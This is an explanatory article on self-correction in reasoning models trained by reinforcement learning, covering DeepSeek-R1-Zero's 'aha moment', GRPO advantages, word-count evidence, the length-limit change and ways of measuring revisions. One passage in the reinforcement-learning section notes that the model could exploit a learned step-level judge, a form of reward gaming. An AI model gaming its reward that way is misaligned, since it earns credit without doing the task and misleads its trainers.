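# Self-correction in language models trained by reinforcement learning: the "aha moment" and its cost in tokens and latency

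## Background: how reasoning models are trained and what self-correction means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives an answer. It self-corrects when it fixes a mistake in its earlier working without outside help. The subject became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers in a fixed format. Partway through training, the model began to stop mid-solution, write "wait" and go back over its steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". Researchers still disagree about whether the name fits, and much of the disagreement depends on how these models produce text and how developers train them.

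### Tokens, base models and reasoning traces

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs on the same question therefore usually give different solutions, and reinforcement learning depends on that variety. The model cannot delete what it has written, so it can correct a mistake only by writing more. Longer output costs users more money and takes longer to generate.

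Pretraining produces a base model. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token across trillions of tokens of text, and every token counts equally, regardless of quality. The resulting model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Some developers add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that may include written-out reasoning, so two base models can differ a lot in how much worked reasoning they were trained on.

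Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. If those responses contain long working, the model learns to write long working. Researchers call the text a model writes before its final answer a reasoning trace. Fine-tuning a model on another model's traces is called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, to distill its finished model, DeepSeek-R1, into several smaller ones (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

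Models that write "wait" have been trained in several ways. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a method now known as zero-RL. DeepSeek-R1 was fine-tuned on a few thousand cleaned-up traces before reinforcement learning. The small distilled models were only fine-tuned. Distillation works very well for small models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by zero-RL for over 10,000 steps solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, while a distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. But a distilled model may have copied the habit of reconsidering from its teacher, so that habit is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning creates.

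The "zero" in zero-RL means no fine-tuning on reasoning traces, though the base model may have seen some during pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that their base model's pretraining data included a good deal of reasoning text, and that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the example to imitate with a check on the outcome. One round goes like this:

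1. Take a question that comes with a reference answer, or a programming task that comes with tests.
2. Sample a group of solutions from the current model. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question.
3. Run the check on each one. A solution with the right final answer gets a reward of 1, any other gets 0.
4. Convert each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the solution did than the rest of its group.
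5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens of solutions with positive advantages become more probable and the tokens of solutions with negative advantages become less probable.
6. Repeat with new questions and the updated model.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO defines the advantage of a solution with reward r as

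A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 sampled solutions are right. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right solution gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The 16 scores sum to zero. A right solution scores higher when right solutions are rarer. If only one of the 16 is right, it gets about +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

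GRPO limits its updates by clipping the effect of large changes in probability and penalising the model for drifting far from a reference copy. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a value network to predict the final reward from a partial solution. GRPO omits this network. One reason DeepSeek's researchers gave is that in a long trace the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward.

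In GRPO with a single reward per solution, every token in the solution carries the same advantage. Take one of the four right solutions above and suppose it spends 200 tokens on a hopeless approach, writes "wait", and recovers. The hopeless approach gets +1.73 along with everything else. Now take one of the twelve wrong solutions and suppose it reached the right answer, doubted it, and switched to a wrong one. Its correct early lines get −0.58. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points to this blurring of credit as a source of noise in training. It averages out only over many samples, to the extent that traces with a certain habit end up right more often than their neighbours. (The original GRPO formula also has a bias connected with the length of solutions, which matters for the theory of why traces grow.)

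The reward has no term for revision, so a solution that is correct at the first attempt scores the same as one that is correct after three revisions. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewards for each step of the working. DeepSeek's researchers gave this up for R1 because they found that steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and that the model could too easily exploit a learned judge. So anything DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned about revising during this stage came from final answers and from solutions it had sampled itself.

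RLVR can only strengthen behavior that appears in the model's samples. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments gave an early hint of this limit. Reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer over several attempts more accurate, but it did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The paper concluded that training seemed to make the model favor correct answers it could already produce, rather than improve its fundamental ability. The model was small and its solutions were short, so the result does not settle whether the same is true of later models.

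### Four things that go by one name

Discussions of the "aha moment" often conflate four events: the model writes a revision marker such as "wait", it re-examines earlier work (reflection), it changes its answer, and it changes its answer from wrong to right. To distinguish them, suppose a trace includes the product 17 × 24, which is 408.

| Text in the trace | Revision marker | Reflection | Answer changes | Wrong to right |
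|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That makes 408. Wait, there is a second part to the question." | yes | no | no | no |
| "That makes 408. Wait, 340 + 68 is 408. Good." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "That makes 408. Wait, 340 + 78 is 418." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "That makes 398. Wait, 340 + 68 is 408." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "That makes 398. Checking: 340 + 68 is 408." | no | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last two rows show self-correction, and one of them has no "wait" in it. The row that ends in "Good" is confirmatory reflection, which may be useful as a check but doesn't change the answer. Counting the word "wait" can fill in only the first of the four yes/no columns.

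Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this gap in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They argue that fine-tuned models and models trained by reinforcement learning both write phrases like "Let me recheck", but that only those trained by reinforcement learning then change wrong answers and keep right ones. Other researchers dispute that these models do so reliably.

Correcting an answer is a different and easier task when the model receives new information, such as a failed software test, a calculator's output or a user's complaint. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model has only its own abilities to rely on. Under this definition, the experimenter can still ask the model to review its answer, as long as the request doesn't hint at whether the answer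 is right. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead classifies reconsideration triggered by the experimenter as extrinsic. The "aha moment" is intrinsic under both definitions because it happens within a single trace and nobody asks for it.

### Earlier attempts at self-correction

Before 2025 the evidence on intrinsic self-correction was mostly discouraging. Huang and colleagues asked models a question, then had them review their answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, two rounds of this lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. The exact sizes of these drops deserve little weight, because GPT-3.5's amounts to only about 16 questions out of 1,319 and the other two models were tested on only 200 questions each. But after two rounds, every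 model tested scored lower than at the start on every benchmark.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of prompting. Huang and colleagues found that several of those gains arose because the experimenters had used the reference answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%, because it never revised a correct answer. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on most questions, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. The researchers' explanation was that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

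In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried to train a model to correct itself. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and asked it after the first attempt to fix any errors. Before this training, the model scored 52.6% on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second.

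Fine-tuning on examples of successful repairs helped little. Models trained this way often made no edits, and what they learned from a fixed set of mistakes did not carry over to the mistakes they made themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt had a related problem, because a model can improve its first answer and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct.

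Their method, SCoRe, blocks that shortcut in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the untrained model's, so that the two attempts differ. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the second reward minus the first. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns the bonus, turning a right answer into a wrong one brings an equal penalty, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra. The trained model scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second, a gain of 4.4 points.

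Kumar and colleagues summarise this as a 15.6-point improvement, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of it came from a fall in the share of problems that went from right to wrong, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, but SCoRe had fewer wrong first answers to correct, and the proportion of those it corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. The team also trained a version for single attempts only, the closest thing in the study to plain RLVR, and its accuracy fell from 61.8% on the first attempt to 59.4% on the second.

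### The four claims in "aha moment"

A few months before DeepSeek's report, prompting models to correct themselves mostly failed, as did fine-tuning them to do it, and reinforcement learning seemed to need a bonus designed to encourage self-correction. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without such a bonus, yet DeepSeek presented it as revising its work, which helps explain why the report drew attention.

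The phrase "aha moment" combines several claims, most of which appear in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in *Nature* that September. One claim is that the behaviour is new. Guo and colleagues write that, given the right incentives, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Testing this requires looking at what the base model wrote before any reinforcement learning. Another claim is that the behaviour appears suddenly, which they link to a jump in the use of "wait" during training. Testing this requires measurements at many points in training. They also present the behaviour as corrective, saying that reflection and the exploration of alternatives substantially improve performance. Testing that requires counting how many answers changed from wrong to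 right and how many changed from right to wrong.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A habit the base model already had may repair errors, and a word can suddenly become common in a model's traces without improving any answers. Some definitions deliberately combine the claims. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count an "aha" on a problem only if earlier versions of the model nearly always failed at it and rarely switched approach, and if the current model's traces that switch approach succeed clearly more often than its traces overall.

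The remaining claim is that self-correction is worth the extra computation. DeepSeek's researchers came closest to making this claim when they praised the model for using more tokens on harder problems, but they acknowledged in the same passage that it still overthinks simple ones. A fair test compares self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, the simplest of which is to sample several solutions and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a method in which copies of a model debate each other. When each method used nine responses, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and voting reached 88.2%. With SCoRe, self-correction did better. Given 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent attempts added 7.4 points of accuracy, while using half of the solutions for corrections added 10.5.

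## The original report: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

### The training run

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find. They argue in the paper's supplement that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a learner would need to see.

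The researchers put each question inside a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with tags around each part. The template did not tell the model to check its reasoning. The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, explains that the researchers avoided "mandating reflective reasoning" so that they could watch what developed without that instruction. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to correct use of the tags.

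The roughly 80,000 training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. In each training step, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million solutions. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which Guo and colleagues estimate cost $202,000, assuming a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

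Two design choices made it easier for the model to change during training. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty for diverging from the reference applied only to recent changes. GRPO also handles this penalty differently from PPO. In PPO, the penalty accumulates with each token, which the researchers suggest may discourage long responses.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. Over the same run, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. On MATH, accuracy on the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Because DeepSeek released the finished model, outsiders can check its performance more easily than they can check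 DeepSeek's account of how it developed during training.

### The published example

The trace that gave the "aha moment" its name concerns this problem: if a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again, which gives

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

After some omitted text, the model writes the famous line, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt ends just before the second squaring in this new attempt.

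The algebra before the "wait" is already correct. The quartic factors as

(x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0

and for a > 1 this has four real roots. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so a solver has to test each root against the original equation. Since x equals a square root, it cannot be negative, which eliminates two of the four. Since √(a + x) equals a − x², that quantity cannot be negative either. Any root of the second factor satisfies x² = x + a, so a − x² equals −x, and the positive root fails. One solution remains:

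x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2

When a = 3, for example, the quartic's roots are 1, −2, and approximately 2.30 and −1.30. Only x = 1 satisfies the original equation, where it gives √(3 − √4) = 1.

A solver could easily make a mistake after reaching the quartic. The equation has no x³ term, so its four roots add up to 0, and a solver who forgets to test them would give 0 as the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have made that mistake in the omitted lines and corrected it after the "wait", but the published excerpt shows no error being fixed. It contains only correct algebra, an interruption and the start of the same algebra again, with no candidate answer before or after the interruption. The excerpt is therefore an example of a revision marker and the beginning of reflection, but not of self-correction.

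It is also a single trace, which the researchers chose because they found it interesting. Even a complete trace containing a real repair would not show how often the model made repairs.

### Word counts and the length limit

The meaning of "aha moment" changed between the two versions of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrated it with the trace above and described it as the model learning to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. By September, Guo and colleagues described it as a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" and had added counts to support this.

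To measure reflection, three experts each proposed words that signal it, then merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Some of these, especially "but" and "evaluate", are also common in working that involves no reflection. The combined count rose gradually during training to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait", however, was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The sudden increase was therefore limited to one word, and Guo and colleagues conclude that reflective behaviour as a whole increased gradually.

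They plot these frequencies on scales that run to 14,000 for the ten words and 1,400 for "wait", so the figures appear to be raw totals, and they mention no adjustment for length. An adjustment matters a lot here because responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If the average response became ten times longer, using the ten words at a constant rate would raise the count tenfold, so a five- to sevenfold rise would mean that the words had become rarer relative to the rest of the text. Tenfold is only an illustration, but without a rate per thousand tokens, the increase in the total is weak evidence that the model became more reflective.

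This objection is weaker for the count of "wait". The word was nearly absent at first, so responses ten times as long would still contain few uses of it. Longer responses alone probably don't explain why it became common, so the model's wording seems to have changed too.

The timing of the spikes in "wait" is a separate problem, because they began at about the same point as a change the experimenters made. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. In their description of the training settings, Guo and colleagues write that response length and performance both jumped substantially at that step "as a result".

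The limit could matter because a solution that runs into it never states a final answer, so it would earn no accuracy reward, however promising its working. Traces with several restarts were at risk of this under the old limit. The higher limit could let some of them finish and earn a reward, and training would then make the patterns in them more probable, including any use of "wait". This is an inference from the reward rules, and DeepSeek reports no test of it. One test would be to continue training a second copy of the model from step 8,200 under the old limit and compare the two.

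The limit also conflicts with the paper's main text, which attributes the growth in thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That description may be fair for the steady growth over the first 8,000 steps, but it contradicts the researchers' own explanation of the late jump. The preprint made a similar statement and didn't mention a length limit in its account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The change in the limit might also explain why the preprint gave the model's AIME accuracy as 71.0% and the paper gave it as 77.9%.

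The spikes came too late to explain much of the improvement on easier problems. The model had reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH early in training and gained little there afterwards. If "wait" improved accuracy, it must have helped mainly on harder problems.

### Model-written text in the pretraining data

A model can also learn to write "wait" from the text it was trained on. This possibility became controversial in January 2025, when press reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web.

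In the supplement, Guo and colleagues say that they pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they did not deliberately add OpenAI-generated text in the final "cooldown" phase. They give the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024. This supports DeepSeek's account, because OpenAI released o1, which the researchers call the first reasoning model, only in September 2024. Any AI-written answers in the data should therefore have come from ordinary chat models, not from models trained to produce long, self-revising traces. But people also write "wait, that's wrong" when they work through problems online, and a base model can learn the habit from them.

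DeepSeek tried to address the worry by applying zero-RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, also before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. On AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's release, the figures were 18.1% and 4.6%. The researchers conclude that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies autonomously through reinforcement learning. But they report only accuracy for this run, without traces or word counts, so it is unclear whether the model learned to reconsider its answers. Other researchers have since done a more direct test by reading what DeepSeek-V3-Base writes before any reinforcement learning.

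### The limits of a single run

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a single training run, shows that a large base model rewarded only for its answers and their format can become far better at competition mathematics while its traces grow longer and come to include the word "wait". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replication attempts support DeepSeek's recipe. He considers the evidence "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance. His judgement does not extend to the timing or usefulness of self-correction.

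A single run is poor evidence about the timing. Training depends on randomly sampled solutions, and a habit that appears by chance in a few successful ones can spread. In a second run from the same base model, the model might start using "wait" often at step 3,000, or use "let me check" instead, or use neither. One run also cannot separate the effect of more training from that of a new length limit when both change together.

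DeepSeek's other attempts suggest that the outcome is not guaranteed. Early in the project, the team tried zero-RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their responses grew longer, both models tended to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, which shows that longer responses can come without better reasoning. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and Guo and colleagues infer that the method needs a sufficiently large model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B improved with only about 7 billion parameters. Its specialised mathematical pretraining is a plausible reason.

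Outsiders cannot repeat the run exactly, more for lack of data than of money. DeepSeek published the finished weights and samples of its data, but not the full training set. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the company zero on each of its first ten indicators, which cover how and where developers get their data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* raises similar objections about undisclosed training data and reproducibility. Other laboratories can apply the same recipe to their own questions, but if "wait" appears at a different point, they won't know whether the data or chance caused the difference.

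### DeepSeek-R1's curated style

The chatty, self-questioning traces that made DeepSeek famous with the public came from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek designed much of that style. Guo and colleagues say the motive was mainly product-related, because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first person.

The researchers collected thousands of prompts, sampled several solutions to each from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. The team preferred traces that began by working out what the question meant and later included reflection and verification. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports collecting examples by directly asking models for detailed answers with reflection and verification. DeepSeek-R1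 had therefore learned from examples of reconsideration before its own reinforcement learning began, so its use of "wait", like a distilled model's, is poor evidence of what the reward creates.

In the supplement, Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style may cause users to trust the model more than they should. They write that these patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate that the model has acquired human-like intelligence or autonomous problem-solving ability. The point about autonomy is in tension with the main text, where they say DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed problem-solving strategies autonomously. Scientific American reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to the referees, but the paper still includes the "aha" trace.

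That trace may not be typical of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the supplement, the model tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". But "I" appears twice in the few lines that DeepSeek published, including once in the "aha" sentence.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, goes further than the supplement. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Kambhampati doubts that the text in a trace corresponds at all to the steps by which the model solves the problem. Since the reward also credits any dead ends before a right answer, Kambhampati finds it strange to conclude that the model has learned something about the process. Revision could still be useful, since a trace can help a model reach an answer without accurately recording how it did so. But these doubts are a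 good reason not to treat a human-sounding "wait" as a report that the model has realised something.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand curated examples raised the model's AIME 2024 score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, before further reinforcement learning. This was still well below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%, even though the new traces were more readable and had reflection written into them. Guo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and later stages brought the finished DeepSeek-R1 to 79.8%.

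### Overthinking

Guo and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 used on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. It solved 61.8% of them and used 8,793 tokens per problem on average. It used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on the easiest to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

The researchers note that the model needs fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1. DeepSeek included short traces for such sums in the curated starting data, which makes this result less impressive. Guo and colleagues admit that the model still overthinks some simple questions even with that help, but they don't say how often this happens or how many tokens it wastes. They suggest that building a token budget into training could widen the gap in token use between easy and hard questions.

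The supplement compares DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not produce long reasoning traces, as evidence that long traces are worth having. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the same competition problems with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of its answers used more tokens in total than one DeepSeek-R1 trace but barely improved its score. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's inability to backtrack or correct itself. But the two models also differ in their pretraining and in nearly all their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the value of self-correction.

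A single DeepSeek-R1 trace gives the right answer on AIME 2024 79.8% of the time, and voting over 64 traces raises this to 86.7%. For 90.0% of the problems, at least one of the 64 traces is right. The researchers acknowledge that a long trace can get stuck on a wrong line of reasoning. On some problems, then, DeepSeek-R1 fails to correct its reasoning within one trace but can reach the right answer by starting again.

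## How self-correction is measured

DeepSeek supported its "aha moment" with a word count. Other researchers have since used four further instruments, and these can give different results for the same text. Suppose a question asks what three adults and four children pay when an adult ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket £7. Here is an invented trace:

1. Three adults pay 3 × 12 = 38.
2. Redoing that product gives 36.
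3. Four children pay 4 × 7 = 28, so the total is 64.
4. Wait, does the question mention a family discount? No.
5. Wait, 36 + 28 = 64. The answer is 64.

The trace contains one self-correction, in line 2. The two lines that open with "wait" fix nothing.

### Counting markers

The cheapest instrument is a list of words and a count of how often they occur. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, averages the count over traces:

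F = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here cᵢ is the number of markers in trace i and N is the number of traces. Like DeepSeek's counts, this average rises with the length of the traces, so Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, use a rate:

rate = 1,000 × occurrences / tokens generated

The invented trace has a raw count of 2 for "wait", or 25 per 1,000 tokens if the trace is 80 tokens long. Neither "wait" marks a repair, and the count misses the repair in line 2.

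Anyone who counts the words on the same list in the same text will get the same number, but the result depends heavily on the list. Kou and colleagues applied several lists to one zero-RL run of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between the start and the end of training, DeepSeek's ten words became 1.9 times as frequent, "wait" alone 2.5 times, and a seven-word list from another project 5.6 times. A list can also miss words a model often uses. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on reasoning traces, writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but "perhaps" 28 times. Some matches are not reflections either. When a panel read 27 uses of "wait" from OLMo-3's mid-training stage, it judged only 15 to be reflective.

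Sampling settings can affect counts even more than the list does, so counts are comparable only when the settings match. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, it wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

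Full traces are not available for some commercial models, so *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* uses the summaries that the companies provide for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. These summaries may easily leave out a "wait". The paper also uses a different word list for each model, so comparisons between models are rough at best.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads a trace and answers a question about it. It can recognise a revision in unfamiliar wording, but the result depends on the question.

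d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro look for reasoning shifts in two stages. A program first searches the trace for any of a long list of cues, from "hold on" to "dead end", and labels traces without one "no shift". GPT-4o then reads the rest and looks for a material revision: a rejected idea, a new candidate answer, a change of method or a resolved contradiction. Uncertain cases count as "no shift". The prompt tells the judge to "Be conservative; these events are rare."

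*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader criterion, counting an "aha moment" whenever GPT-4o finds either backtracking or verification in a response. Its prompt pushes GPT-4o towards yes by telling it to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". Because the other study's prompt pushes the judge towards no, the two studies' rates can't be compared.

For the invented trace, the answer to the broad question should be yes, since the check in line 5 is enough. Under the two-stage rule the answer should be no, because no revision follows the trace's cue and the actual repair has no cue.

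The two-stage rule misses changes of approach that aren't marked by a cue word. To see how much this matters, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had people read 100 responses without cue words, and the readers found no shifts. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the rule found shifts in only 2.65% of the same small model's mathematics traces, so it could be missing as many as it finds.

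Some definitions of self-correction limit what a study can measure. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the judge looks for self-correction only in solutions that end in the right answer, then sorts the cases by whether evidence or suspicion alone triggered them. This works for studying triggers, but it can't show how often self-correction succeeds, because it excludes solutions that end in a wrong answer.

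### Extracting candidate answers

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) track the answers in a trace rather than judging whether passages look reflective. They number the lines and have a language model list every line that answers the question or leaves only a trivial step to reach the answer. A separate rule-based program, not the language model, compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it true (T) or false (F).

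Each pair of successive candidate answers falls into one of five types. Two are confirmatory: the model repeats a right answer (T→T) or repeats the same wrong answer (F→F). One is corrective, where the model replaces a wrong answer with the right one (F→T). In the other two, the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one (T→F) or replaces a wrong answer with a different wrong answer (also F→F).

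The invented trace has two candidate answers, 64 in line 3 and 64 in line 5, so it counts as one T→T and no corrections. The repair in line 2 isn't counted because 38 and 36 are intermediate values. Kang and colleagues define reflection as the text between candidate answers, so everything before the first one counts as forward reasoning, however much backtracking it contains. Their "correct first answer" may therefore follow several repairs.

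There are two ways to report corrections, and they can sound very different. One is the share of all transitions that are F→T. The other is the chance of recovering from a wrong answer:

p(F→T) = F→T transitions / all transitions that start from a wrong answer

Suppose a model makes 100 transitions, 90 from right answers and 10 from wrong ones, and fixes 2 of the 10. Only 2% of its transitions are corrective, but p(F→T) is 20%. The share of corrective transitions is the natural measure for judging wasted tokens, while p(F→T) is better for judging whether the model can fix a mistake. A model that is usually right at first will have a low share even if it fixes every mistake.

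### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when events are rare, because two judges who always answered "no shift" would agree every time. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried five wordings of their judge's prompt, the labels agreed on 98–99% of traces, but κ was only 0.66 to 0.77.

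Published comparisons with human judgment cover different tasks and measure different kinds of error, so their results can all be true even though they seem to conflict. GPT-4o's agreement with a human majority vote on reasoning shifts was κ = 0.79, and people accepted 94% of the candidate answers that Kang and colleagues extracted. But one of the judges that Kou and colleagues tested found revisions becoming rarer during training when human labels showed them becoming more common.

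The 0.79 comes from 20 traces, and GPT-4o matched the human majority on 18 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that 90% match rate is about 68% to 99%. Individual people agreed with each other much less, at κ = 0.42, and GPT-4o agreed with individuals at 0.51. Agreement with the majority can be higher because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, but the lower agreement between individuals suggests that people find a "shift" hard to recognise. The instructions also differed. The human labellers had to ignore small fixes and look for a change of method, while GPT-4o could also accept a corrected hypothesis.

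Finding a candidate answer is an easier task. The 94% figure is based on 426 candidates from 100 traces, a decent sample, and four versions of the extractor placed the first candidate at similar points. However, the human check covered only the candidates the extractor had found, so it doesn't measure how many answers the extractor missed. The extractor can create a false F→T transition by mistaking an intermediate number for an answer, or hide a real one by missing a wrong answer. A 6% error rate is a concern because F→T transitions make up less than 2% of transitions for most models.

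Kou and colleagues studied whether the rate of revision changes between two checkpoints, the OLMo-3 base model and a late checkpoint. A panel labelled 60 sentences from the two. After weighting to represent all sentences, the panel's labels gave revision rates of 1.3% for the base model and 15.9% for the late checkpoint. The main judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, agreed with the panel at κ = 0.64 but gave rates of 26.0% and 12.9%, a fall instead of a rise. A second judge, with κ = 0.71, gave 1.5% and 12.9%.

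A judge can have a respectable κ and still reverse a trend. In a hypothetical example, people and a judge label 100 sentences from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one. People find 5 revisions in the early set and 10 in the late set. The judge finds all of these but also wrongly flags 10 early sentences, so its count falls from 15 to 10 when it should rise. It still agrees with people on 190 of the 200 sentences, which gives κ = 0.72. Agreement statistics pool all the errors, but the measured trend depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across checkpoints. In the OLMo-3 audit, they were uneven because the main judge flagged far too many sentences from the base model.

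The audit gives good reason to be cautious about judges, but it measures the trend poorly. The 95% interval for the late human figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel also settled its labels by discussion, so nobody knows how well its members would have agreed independently.

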